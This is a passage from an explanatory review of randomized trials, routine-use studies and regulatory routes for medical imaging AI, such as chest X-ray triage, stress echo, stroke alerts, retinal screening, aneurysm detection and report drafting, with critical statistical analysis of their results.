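| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
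| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The AI flagged 53 cancers that the report did not, which is the trial's best hint that AI could lead to earlier diagnosis. If staff had followed up those flags, some patients might have had a CT while their cancer was still at an early stage.

But "abnormal" meant any of the 29 findings that the software looks for, so the software may have flagged an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. The staff who wrote the reports could also see the AI's marks, so they may have considered and rejected some of them. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which expert review showed that the person reporting had definitely made a mistake.

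Following up every flag would also take a lot of work. The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action on 4,994, or 19%. They saw nothing that needed action on the other 21,511. The paper's abstract says 6,750 needed action, but this appears to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed.

On 1,231 X-rays, the experts suspected lung cancer or saw a nodule that needed a CT, and doctors later diagnosed 284 lung cancers in that group. Most of these patients already had an abnormal report, because the disagreement could concern a different finding. Doctors also diagnosed 57 cancers in patients whose X-rays the experts thought needed no action, which suggests that some tumours were not recognisable even on a second look. A quick human review of each disagreement seems more practical than a CT for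 every AI flag, but it needs its own trial.

### PROTEUS: choosing patients for angiography

Unlike LungIMPACT, which made the AI's findings available in both arms, PROTEUS compared decisions made with and without AI findings. PROTEUS studied stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart at rest and under stress from exercise or a drug. If a section of heart wall moves poorly under stress, the artery supplying it may be narrowed. Doctors then decide whether to order coronary angiography, an invasive test in which they inject contrast into the heart's arteries.

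The researchers randomized 2,341 patients at 20 UK hospitals between November 2021 and June 2023. In the AI arm, doctors received a report from EchoGo Pro, which estimates the likelihood of severe coronary disease. A committee of cardiologists checked whether each decision about referral for angiography was right. A referral was correct if angiography led to a diagnosis of severe disease that needed a procedure to restore blood flow. A decision not to refer was wrong if the patient had a heart attack or died of heart disease within six months. The patient and hospital counts come from the European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024).

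| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomized | 1,175 | 1,166 |
| Referred for angiography | 36 | 49 |
| Correct referrals | 27 | 34 |
| Not referred, then had a heart attack or cardiac death | 22 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 55.1% | 64.2% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 98.6% |

The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AUROC of decisions made with AI was at most 0.05 lower than that of decisions made without it. The AUROC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, a difference of 0.09 before rounding. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the AI could have made decisions much worse or much better, and the trial missed its endpoint.

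These AUROCs are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. For a single yes-or-no decision, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average would be about 0.77 without AI and 0.81 with it, so the reported figures must come from some other calculation.

In *PROTEUS*, Upton attributes the missed endpoint to a referral rate of about 8%, compared with the 15% expected from earlier UK practice. The 85 referrals are under 4% of all the patients in the trial, so the 8% presumably refers to a smaller group. *Changes in coronary disease management decisions in real-world practice* independently reports that UK doctors became less likely to refer patients for angiography after a positive stress test, mainly patients with moderately reduced blood flow.

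More referrals would have helped, but probably not enough. Doubling the number of informative patients narrows a confidence interval by about 30%, so with the same difference of 0.09, the lower limit would have risen from −0.22 to about −0.13, still below −0.05. Sensitivity depended on only 102 patients: the 61 correct referrals and the 41 who had an event without being referred.

The endpoint also missed some errors. If a patient with a severely narrowed artery was not referred and stayed well for six months, the decision counted as correct. This problem of missing confirming tests also affected the Turkish chest X-ray study.

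The results suggested that AI might help at hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms, where doctors have less practice. Upton rightly calls these subgroup results "hypothesis-generating". If researchers test ten subgroups in which a treatment has no effect, the chance that at least one will appear significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming independent tests. Dividing 102 informative patients into subgroups also leaves few in each.

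Some later accounts nevertheless emphasize the subgroup result over the main one. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review from March 2026, describes PROTEUS as showing more consistent decisions among less experienced clinicians and does not mention the missed endpoint in that passage. Upton and another developer of the software founded Ultromics, which sells it, and hold shares in the company. Another trial of EchoGo Pro, EASE, is under way.

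### A blinded trial of heart measurements

Doctors in PROTEUS knew when they were using AI, which could have changed how carefully they looked. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by hiding whether AI or a sonographer had made the first measurement of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A sonographer usually traces the chamber's outline first, and a cardiologist then checks and corrects it.

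Researchers randomly assigned 3,495 stored heart scans from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles to receive a first tracing from either AI or one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then made the final measurements. When asked whether AI or a sonographer had done the first tracing, the cardiologists guessed correctly for 32% of the scans, incorrectly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

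Cardiologists changed the ejection fraction estimate by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of scans traced by the AI and 27.2% of those traced by sonographers. The AI also saved the sonographer about two minutes per scan and the cardiologist about ten seconds.

A cardiologist may accept a first measurement because it looks plausible, whether AI or a sonographer made it. Comparing the final measurement with the patient's original report is a better check, because a cardiologist wrote that report years earlier without seeing the new tracing. Final measurements differed from the original report by an average of 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group. The AI's advantage was real but small compared with the ordinary disagreement between cardiologists.

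The AI had been trained on scans from Stanford, so the trial was also an external test. But the researchers excluded 274 scans that sonographers could not trace, and on the poor-quality scans that remained, cardiologists changed the AI's measurements almost as much as they changed the sonographers'. The scans dated from 2019, so the new measurements did not affect anyone's treatment, and in that respect the trial resembles a very large, well-blinded reader study.

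### Stroke: faster treatment and patient outcomes

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, but patients are less likely to recover the longer they wait. Faster care is therefore more likely to improve health for these patients than in many other settings.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software from Viz.ai that looks for blockages in large arteries on CT angiography, a CT scan of the arteries. The software alerts the stroke team through a phone app, where they can view the images and message each other. The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually gets the intervention but at different times. None of the four Houston-area hospitals had the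 alerts for the first four months. The researchers then switched them on at one hospital roughly every six weeks, in random order except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more preparation.

This design helps separate the effect of AI from general improvement over time. Hospitals were already trying to speed up thrombectomy, so a before-and-after comparison could have made gains from those efforts look like an effect of the software.

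Among 243 patients who had thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes after. The adjusted reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). When the researchers also adjusted for the month of treatment, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. They could not separate the effect of detection from the effects of group messaging or of staff working faster because colleagues could see their progress.

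The effect on health was unclear. At 90 days, 42% of patients treated after activation could live independently, compared with 32% before, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a drop that Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not fully explain. An 11-minute saving seems unlikely to more than halve deaths. The later group had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery (13% versus 21%), and such differences can easily arise with only four hospitals. The trial included only patients who had thrombectomy, so its results don't cover false alerts or patients who missed treatment because nobody recognised the clot.

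A trial needs many more patients to detect a change in outcomes. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a proportion p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in independence from 32% to 42% would take about 360 patients per group. If an 11-minute difference raised it only to 34%, the trial would need about 8,700 patients per group, and even more if it randomized hospitals instead of patients.

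*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial that randomized 77 hospitals in China and enrolled 21,603 patients within a week of a stroke. Over three months, patients at hospitals with the AI decision support system had significantly fewer new vascular events, such as another stroke.

The number of patients overstates the trial's precision because it randomized hospitals. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between patients at the same hospital, the variance grows by a factor of about

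1 + (m − 1)ρ

GOLDEN BRIDGE II averaged 281 patients per hospital. If the correlation between outcomes of patients in the same hospital (ρ) were 0.01, clustering would increase the variance of the estimated effect by a factor of 3.8, and the 21,603 patients would provide about as much information as 5,700 individually randomized patients.

The trial reported in the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) is good evidence that AI can improve outcomes in stroke care, but weaker evidence that imaging AI can. The intervention, described there as "multifaceted", supported both treatment in hospital and the prevention of further strokes, so better prescribing could account for much of the benefit.

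### Retinal screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight, and treatment can often prevent blindness. Many patients never have the recommended eye examination because it requires another appointment. AI that reads retinal photographs without a clinician can give a result during an ordinary diabetes visit.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the ACCESS trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomized 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI examination at the diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor plus education about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

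The size of the difference is unsurprising, because the AI group had the examination on the spot. The result is still useful, since missed appointments were the problem the researchers wanted to solve.

Wolf and colleagues also found that of the 25 patients in whom the AI reported eye disease, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. They compare this with 22% in the referral group, but those 25 patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the referral group included everyone sent for a routine check. Of all 81 patients randomized to the AI group, 16 (20%) saw an eye doctor, about the same share as in the referral group. The AI directed those visits to patients more likely to need them, whereas none of the 18 patients examined in the referral group had diabetic eye disease.

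Many of the AI's positive results were probably wrong. Compared with specialist review of the photographs, the AI had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 positive patients had the disease. The trial did not measure vision, and the software was not FDA-cleared for patients this young.

RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda, is a fairer test of whether an immediate result encourages follow-up, because it randomized only patients whom the AI had already flagged. According to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 275 such patients received either the AI's result immediately or a referral later, after a person had graded their photographs. Of those who got an immediate result, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p =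 0.048).

### Recent trials in ultrasound, CT and MRI

In the 2025 fetal ultrasound trial *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, 58 sonographers scanned 78 pregnant participants, 26 of whom had a fetus with a heart defect, a far higher proportion than in routine screening. The AI saved 13 standard views and took four measurements, and the sonographer made the diagnosis. Sensitivity was 88.9% with AI and 81.5% without, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −15.9 to 30.7 percentage points. Scans with AI were shorter, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI saves time than that it improves detection.

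*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* describes a study in which 24 trainees scanned the upper abdomen of three volunteers with and without AI guidance, in random order. The software labelled organs and graded image quality, but it brought no immediate improvement.

A larger CT trial, IDEAL, tests AI that looks for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a double-blind design in which radiologists receive output from either the real AI or a sham version, without knowing which. The sham keeps the mere presence of software from affecting only one group. According to a copy of the trial's registration from Tundra Space, under the same title, the trial plans to include 6,450 patients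 at 21 hospitals in China and was due to finish in December 2026.

IDEAL's main endpoints are the sensitivity and specificity of the radiologists' diagnoses, with patient outcomes as secondary endpoints. The patient outcomes will matter because many small aneurysms never burst and treating them carries risks. A planned successor, IDEAL 2, will introduce the AI in stages at more than 72 regional hospitals and enrol over 14,400 patients, according to Tundra Space's *Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial of AI-Assisted CTA Detection for Intracranial Aneurysms*.

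AI can also select patients for another scan. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI reading of mammograms identified women at high risk despite a negative result. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure".

| Trial | Setting | AI role | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
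| LungIMPACT, 2026 | 93,326 chest X-rays, five English NHS trusts | Moves suspicious X-rays up the list | Time to CT and lung cancer diagnosis | No significant difference, though reports came 13 hours sooner |
| PROTEUS, 2024 | 2,341 patients, 20 UK hospitals | Assesses stress echocardiograms | Correct referral for angiography | Missed non-inferiority |
| Blinded heart-function trial, 2023 | 3,495 stored scans, Los Angeles | Makes the first measurement | Changes of more than 5 points by a cardiologist | 16.8% with AI, 27.2% with sonographers |
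| Houston stroke trial, 2023 | 243 thrombectomy patients, four hospitals | Alerts the stroke team | Time from arrival to thrombectomy | 11 minutes faster, no clear change in disability |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II, 2026 | 21,603 stroke patients, 77 Chinese hospitals | Supports treatment and prevention | New vascular events at three months | Fewer events with AI |
| ACCESS, 2024 | 164 young people with diabetes, United States | Reads retinal photographs without a clinician | Completed eye examination | 100% with AI, 22% with referral |
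| RAIDERS | 275 patients with positive AI results, Rwanda | Gives an immediate result | Attendance at referral | 51.5% with an immediate result, 39.6% with a delayed one |
| PROMETHEUS, 2025 | 78 pregnant participants, one hospital | Saves standard views and measures the fetus | Detection of fetal malformations | No significant difference, shorter scans |

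## Studies of imaging AI in routine use

A randomized trial covers a set number of patients, but a hospital may run the same software for years while its scanners, staff and patients change. Studies of routine use show how the software performs over that time. They cost less than trials and often include many more scans, but they are weaker in one respect because they don't assign the AI at random.

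### Comparisons without randomization

The simplest design compares the months before a hospital installs AI with the months after. A change in case mix, the kinds of patients and scans a department handles, can easily distort the comparison. Suppose simple X-rays take 2 minutes to report and complex ones take 6. If half are simple, the average is 4 minutes. If a new outpatient clinic then raises the simple share to 70%, the average falls to 3.2 minutes, which looks like a 20% gain even if the AI saves no time.

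Changes in staffing and software cause a similar problem, because hospitals often hire people or replace other software when they introduce AI, as in the Scottish evaluation of lung cancer care. Learning can bias the result in either direction. Radiologists may be slow in their first weeks with a new tool, which hides a later benefit, or they may get better at their job for reasons unrelated to the tool.

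A matched study pairs each scan read with AI with a similar scan read without it, such as one of the same body part read by the same radiologist. This would fix the problem in the X-ray example, but researchers can only match on things the hospital records. If radiologists tend to use the AI on straightforward scans, the two groups will still differ in difficulty unless difficulty is recorded.

Researchers can also use a second hospital without AI to estimate what would have happened anyway:

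effect of AI = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

If the wait for a report falls from 50 hours to 40 at a hospital that adopts the AI and from 50 to 44 at one that doesn't, the estimated effect of the AI is 4 of the 10 hours saved. This estimate is valid only if waits at both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

Monitoring studies compare the software's output with reports and later diagnoses. Some run the AI silently, so that radiologists never see the results. These silent studies can measure accuracy on ordinary patients, but not how the AI changes their care.

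### Efficiency in 38 implementation studies

*Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies found in searches that ended in May 2023. Most were in radiology, and five were in gastroenterology. Of the 31 studies that reported on efficiency, 22 found an improvement, seven found no change and two found a decline.

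Those counts are weaker evidence for AI than they look. Of the 37 non-randomized studies, the reviewers rated 32 at serious or critical risk of bias and only one at low risk. The one randomized study was also at high risk. Eighteen of the 38 studies reported a potentially relevant conflict of interest, and nine only approximated routine work. Counting studies also gives a saving of five seconds the same weight as a saving of an hour. And a faster step may not speed up the rest of a patient's care. It did not in LungIMPACT, where reporting was 13 hours faster.

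Detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)). Wenderott and colleagues found that automatic delivery of results helped, while distracting alarms were a hindrance. In hospitals that had fully adopted a tool, the reported barriers mainly concerned its reliability. Only three of the 38 studies they reviewed described a deployment strategy.

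### Retinal screening in Thailand

The best-known example of accurate software that did not suit the clinics using it comes from Thailand, where Google tested a model for diabetic eye disease. In a 2019 test on 25,326 stored photographs from the national screening programme, the model's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%. But that test used only photographs clear enough to assess.

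For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupil, which makes the photograph dim. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. Nurses found this frustrating because some rejected images looked usable to them.

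The clinics were told to refer patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist. This could mean a long trip and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed results that were supposed to be immediate.

Referring patients whose images the model rejects can greatly reduce its specificity in practice. If 21% of healthy patients have ungradable images and the model is 96% specific on the rest, it clears only 76% of healthy patients (0.79 × 96%). The other 24% get a referral, compared with the 4% implied by the model's laboratory specificity.

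Later prospective results were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 on 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites. The system detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same photographs. The sites referred 31.5% of the patients, some for ungradable images or poor eyesight rather than disease. Wenderott and colleagues note that the researchers still had to cope with paper records and slow internet. The 2022 study supports the model's accuracy in ordinary clinics, but it had no comparison group and can't show whether fewer people lost their sight.

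### Brain aneurysms at Northwell Health

In September 2026, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, published a silent study of Aidoc's aneurysm software. Radiologists read 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries as usual, without seeing the AI's results. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, a 39% increase over what they found alone (Imaging Technology News, *Real-World Study*, 2026). The radiologists found 30 that the software missed, and 46 of the software's 101 extra findings were false alarms (O'Sullivan, *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, 2026).

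The published counts and percentages are enough to reconstruct the rest.

| Who reported an aneurysm | Aneurysm present | No aneurysm |
|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist | 110 | 0 |
| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |
| Neither | None counted | 3,604 |

The AI found 165 of 195 aneurysms (a sensitivity of 84.6%), and the radiologists found 140 (71.8%). When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI.

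Both sensitivities are probably too high, because the total of 195 excludes aneurysms that the AI and the radiologists both missed. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 15 more aneurysms (55 × 30 ÷ 110), and sensitivity would be 79% for the AI and 67% for the radiologists. The real number missed by both is likely higher, since tiny aneurysms are hard for both to detect.

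The AI was much more useful for inpatients than for outpatients. Among inpatients, it found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four more and raised more false alarms than that. A hospital could reasonably start by using the software for inpatients and emergency patients.

Software from another company gave a similar yield. Researchers at Stony Brook University ran RapidAI's product on 11,694 consecutive scans. It found 150 aneurysms that were not in the reports and missed 63 that radiologists had found, according to AuntMinnie's *AANS* (2025). That is about 13 extra aneurysms per 1,000 scans, compared with 14 at Northwell.

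The 39% gain is the most the software could add, and only if radiologists accepted all 55 correct findings. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists an aneurysm tool's output for MRI scans. The radiologists' sensitivity did not improve significantly, and both junior and senior readers took longer. The tool and the type of scan were different, so this doesn't contradict the Northwell result, but it's a good reason not to assume that radiologists would have reported all 55 extra aneurysms.

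The study also did not establish how the extra detections would affect patients. Most of the added aneurysms were small. Shlomit Stein, who led the study, argues that small ones can still matter because the risk of bleeding also depends on shape and location, as O'Sullivan reports. But many small aneurysms never burst and treatment has risks, so only a trial that follows patients, as IDEAL does, can show whether finding more of them helps.

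### Radiology reports drafted by AI

Tools that draft reports change a radiologist's work more than an aneurysm alert does, because the radiologist starts from the AI's text. Researchers at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago built their own model to draft reports for all plain X-rays and used it in live care from November 2023 to April 2024. In a 2025 paper, they compared 11,980 X-rays reported using a draft with the same number reported before they introduced the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160.

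Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. This is reassuring about large harms, but the sample was too small to rule out smaller ones. If 400 reports came from each group and 4% of them contained an important error, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.7 percentage points. The drafts could therefore have raised the error rate from 4% to 6% without producing a significant difference.

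The Northwestern team also used the draft reports to flag unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed treatment. Among 97,651 X-rays, sensitivity was 72.7% and specificity 99.9%. At that specificity, staff would get about 100 false alarms, which is manageable. But the system missed about 27% of these pneumothoraxes, so staff couldn't rule one out because there was no alert.

The radiologist Nina Kottler gives larger efficiency gains than Northwestern, 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports (Hall, 2026, in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*). If "efficiency" means reports per hour, a 31% gain is equivalent to 24% less time per report, which is closer to Northwestern's result.

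In November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results on errors in radiology reports written with and without First Read, its investigational drafting tool. The results cover more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent specialist radiologists rated each report without knowing whether First Read had helped to write it. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard system in which one radiologist scores another's reading. The table gives the results from Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

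| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports the reviewer agreed with | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports the reviewer agreed with | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

First Read was associated with 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports, which Aidoc describes as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation.

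Bias is harder to exclude. Hiding the tool's use from reviewers stops them from favouring it, unless they recognise its style, but doesn't make the two sets of scans equally difficult. If better radiologists adopted First Read sooner, or radiologists used it mostly on simpler scans, the reports written with it would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. Randomly choosing which scans get a draft would resolve this fairly cheaply. A reviewer's opinion is also a weaker reference standard than a final diagnosis.

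The results are still more encouraging than Northwestern's, which showed a gain in speed and no detectable change in accuracy. Aidoc says First Read is also meant to reduce reporting time. A fair test would measure speed and accuracy in the same cases, since a radiologist can save time by checking the draft less carefully.

### Loss of skill

Even when AI helps, clinicians may get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

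Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, whether a doctor had AI for an examination depended on its date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

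| | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. In a commentary published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London wrote that the findings should temper enthusiasm for adopting such tools quickly.

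The study is still a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses of that design. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't record.

The third row of the table somewhat supports these objections. If the doctors had only lost unaided skill, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. It was 3 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Something else may have lowered detection in both later groups, or the AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill.

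Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to find an adenoma. They may have kept the ability but searched less carefully because they were used to AI marking suspicious spots. Carelessness would be easier to reverse than lost skill. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving AI to some centres and not others, then testing the doctors at both without it at regular intervals.

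The same effect may not occur in radiology, where the reader can re-examine a still image as often as necessary. A department can check for it by having its radiologists read a random few per cent of scans before they see the AI's output, and tracking their accuracy over the years.

### Monitoring when the true diagnosis arrives late

A hospital also needs to know whether the software is getting worse. It can't recalculate sensitivity every month, because an aneurysm that nobody reported may go undiscovered until it bleeds years later, when the patient may be at a different hospital. In the meantime, staff have to rely on indirect signs.

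Input drift, a distribution shift in the images that appears while the software is in use, is the earliest warning that accuracy may have changed. Staff cannot confirm a change in accuracy from drift alone. To detect drift, they can track the scanner model, slice thickness, radiation dose, reconstruction and brightness, and compare them with those of the scans on which they first tested the software. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* reports that Aidoc's aneurysm tool gave inconsistent results when the dose and reconstruction of the CT scans varied. The installed system also screened out scans with too much movement or metal, or too little contrast in the arteries, so a rise in the number of rejected scans is another useful warning sign.

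The alert rate, the share of scans that the software flags, is just as easy to track. It depends on accuracy and prevalence together:

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

At Northwell the software flagged 211 of 3,856 scans, or 5.5%. A hospital with the same rate and 1,000 scans a month would expect about 55 alerts a month, and random variation would leave nearly every month's count between 33 and 76. If a scanner upgrade cut sensitivity from 85% to 60%, alerts would fall to about 42 a month, still well within that range. Over six months, however, the total would be about 254 instead of 328, far below the range expected from chance over that period.

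An alert rate can also stay steady while the software gets worse. If the same upgrade lowered specificity by 1.3 percentage points, 12 extra false alarms a month would replace the 12 lost detections. A new stroke clinic could raise the rate with no change in accuracy, because more of the patients would be ill.

Comparing the AI's output with radiologists' reports gives a better measure of its accuracy. A New York network of 19 hospitals did this for software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The AI and the radiologists agreed on 98% of 32,501 scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. To find out which was right when they disagreed, experts would need to review only about 650 scans.

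This kind of review can help the patients concerned if it is done quickly. In an earlier programme that Aidoc describes, four radiologists checked disagreements every day and added any missed clot to the report. The software flagged 335 scans over four months, and the review confirmed 236 of them (70%). The radiologists reviewed only scans the AI had flagged, so they could not find clots that the AI had missed.

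Disagreement between radiologists and the AI is less informative if the radiologists see the AI's output first, as they did in the New York network. Automation bias may lead them to accept the AI's mistakes, which raises the agreement rate while care gets worse. Having radiologists record their opinion before seeing the AI's output for a small random share of scans avoids this.

An expert needs to reread a random sample of the scans on which neither the AI nor the radiologist flagged anything. The sample has to be large. If there were 15 aneurysms among the 3,604 Northwell scans that neither flagged, a random sample of 300 would contain about one on average and have a 27% chance of containing none.

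Hospitals can find more misses with the same number of rereads by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as scans that scored just below the threshold. Suppose experts reread half of those and 2% of the rest. Each miss they find in the first group counts as two in the estimate of total misses, and each one in the second group counts as 50. The estimate is unbiased if they choose scans at random within each group, though a single miss in the second group will change it a lot.

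Some patients eventually get a firm diagnosis from a biopsy, a later scan or a readmission. The hospital can use these diagnoses to check the AI only if it has stored the AI's original score, the threshold and the software version for every scan, including those that raised no alert.

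## What regulators require before and after marketing

A regulator usually has to authorize imaging AI before a company can sell it to hospitals. The FDA and its European counterparts ask for evidence that the software can do the specific job the company claims, and for many products that evidence is a test on stored scans. They don't require a randomized trial for most products.

### The three US routes

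The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging AI is in the middle one, class II. To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its product is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The company does not have to show that its product helps patients if nobody showed that for the predicate.

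The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate and carry low or moderate risk. When the FDA authorises such a device, it sets "special controls", the tests and labelling required for every device of that type. Later products can use the first one as a predicate and take the cheaper 510(k) route, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

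Premarket approval is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The company must prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data. The first entry on the FDA's list, a mammography program from 1998, was approved this way, but in 2020 the FDA moved that kind of software to class II.

Within class II, the evidence depends on the job.

| Job | Usual main evidence | What it leaves open |
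|---|---|---|
| Triage | The software alone on stored scans, and the time it takes to send an alert | Whether earlier reading changes care |
| Detection | A reader study with and without the software | Whether clinicians behave the same way at work |
| Diagnosis | A reader study, ideally with biopsy or follow-up as the reference standard | Whether better diagnoses improve treatment |
| Autonomous reading | A prospective study in the clinics that will use it | Whether patients do better than with ordinary care |

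The demands rise as the clinician's role shrinks.

ChestView, chest X-ray software from Gleamer, is a typical detection product that draws labelled boxes around suspicious areas. The FDA cleared it in February 2025. According to Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA records, ChestView raised AUROC by 0.158 among emergency physicians and 0.057 among radiologists in a reader study of 240 cases. A triage product for the same X-rays could have reached the market without a reader study.

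### The 2018 retinal trial

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, its first autonomous diagnostic AI, through the De Novo route. IDx-DR reads photographs of both eyes from a patient with diabetes. If it detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient comes back for screening in 12 months. It can also reject photographs as too poor to read.

A pivotal trial is the main study behind an application to a regulator. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic eye disease at primary care clinics, where the system would later be used. Certified photographers also took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The reference standard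 therefore drew on better images than the AI received. The University of Iowa (2018) gives the counts for the 819 patients who had results from both the AI and the reading centre.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 173 | 65 |
| AI negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. Of the 581 patients whom the AI would have sent home for a year, 25 (4.3%) had disease that needed a specialist.

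The trial also counted patients the AI couldn't read, whom a test on selected photographs would have left out. The AI gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients who had a diagnosis from the reading centre. That is a far smaller share than in the Thai clinics, where the Google system rejected a fifth of the images. Even if all 33 patients were healthy and the clinics referred them all, specificity would have been 85%. Like the later Thai study, the trial had no comparison group.

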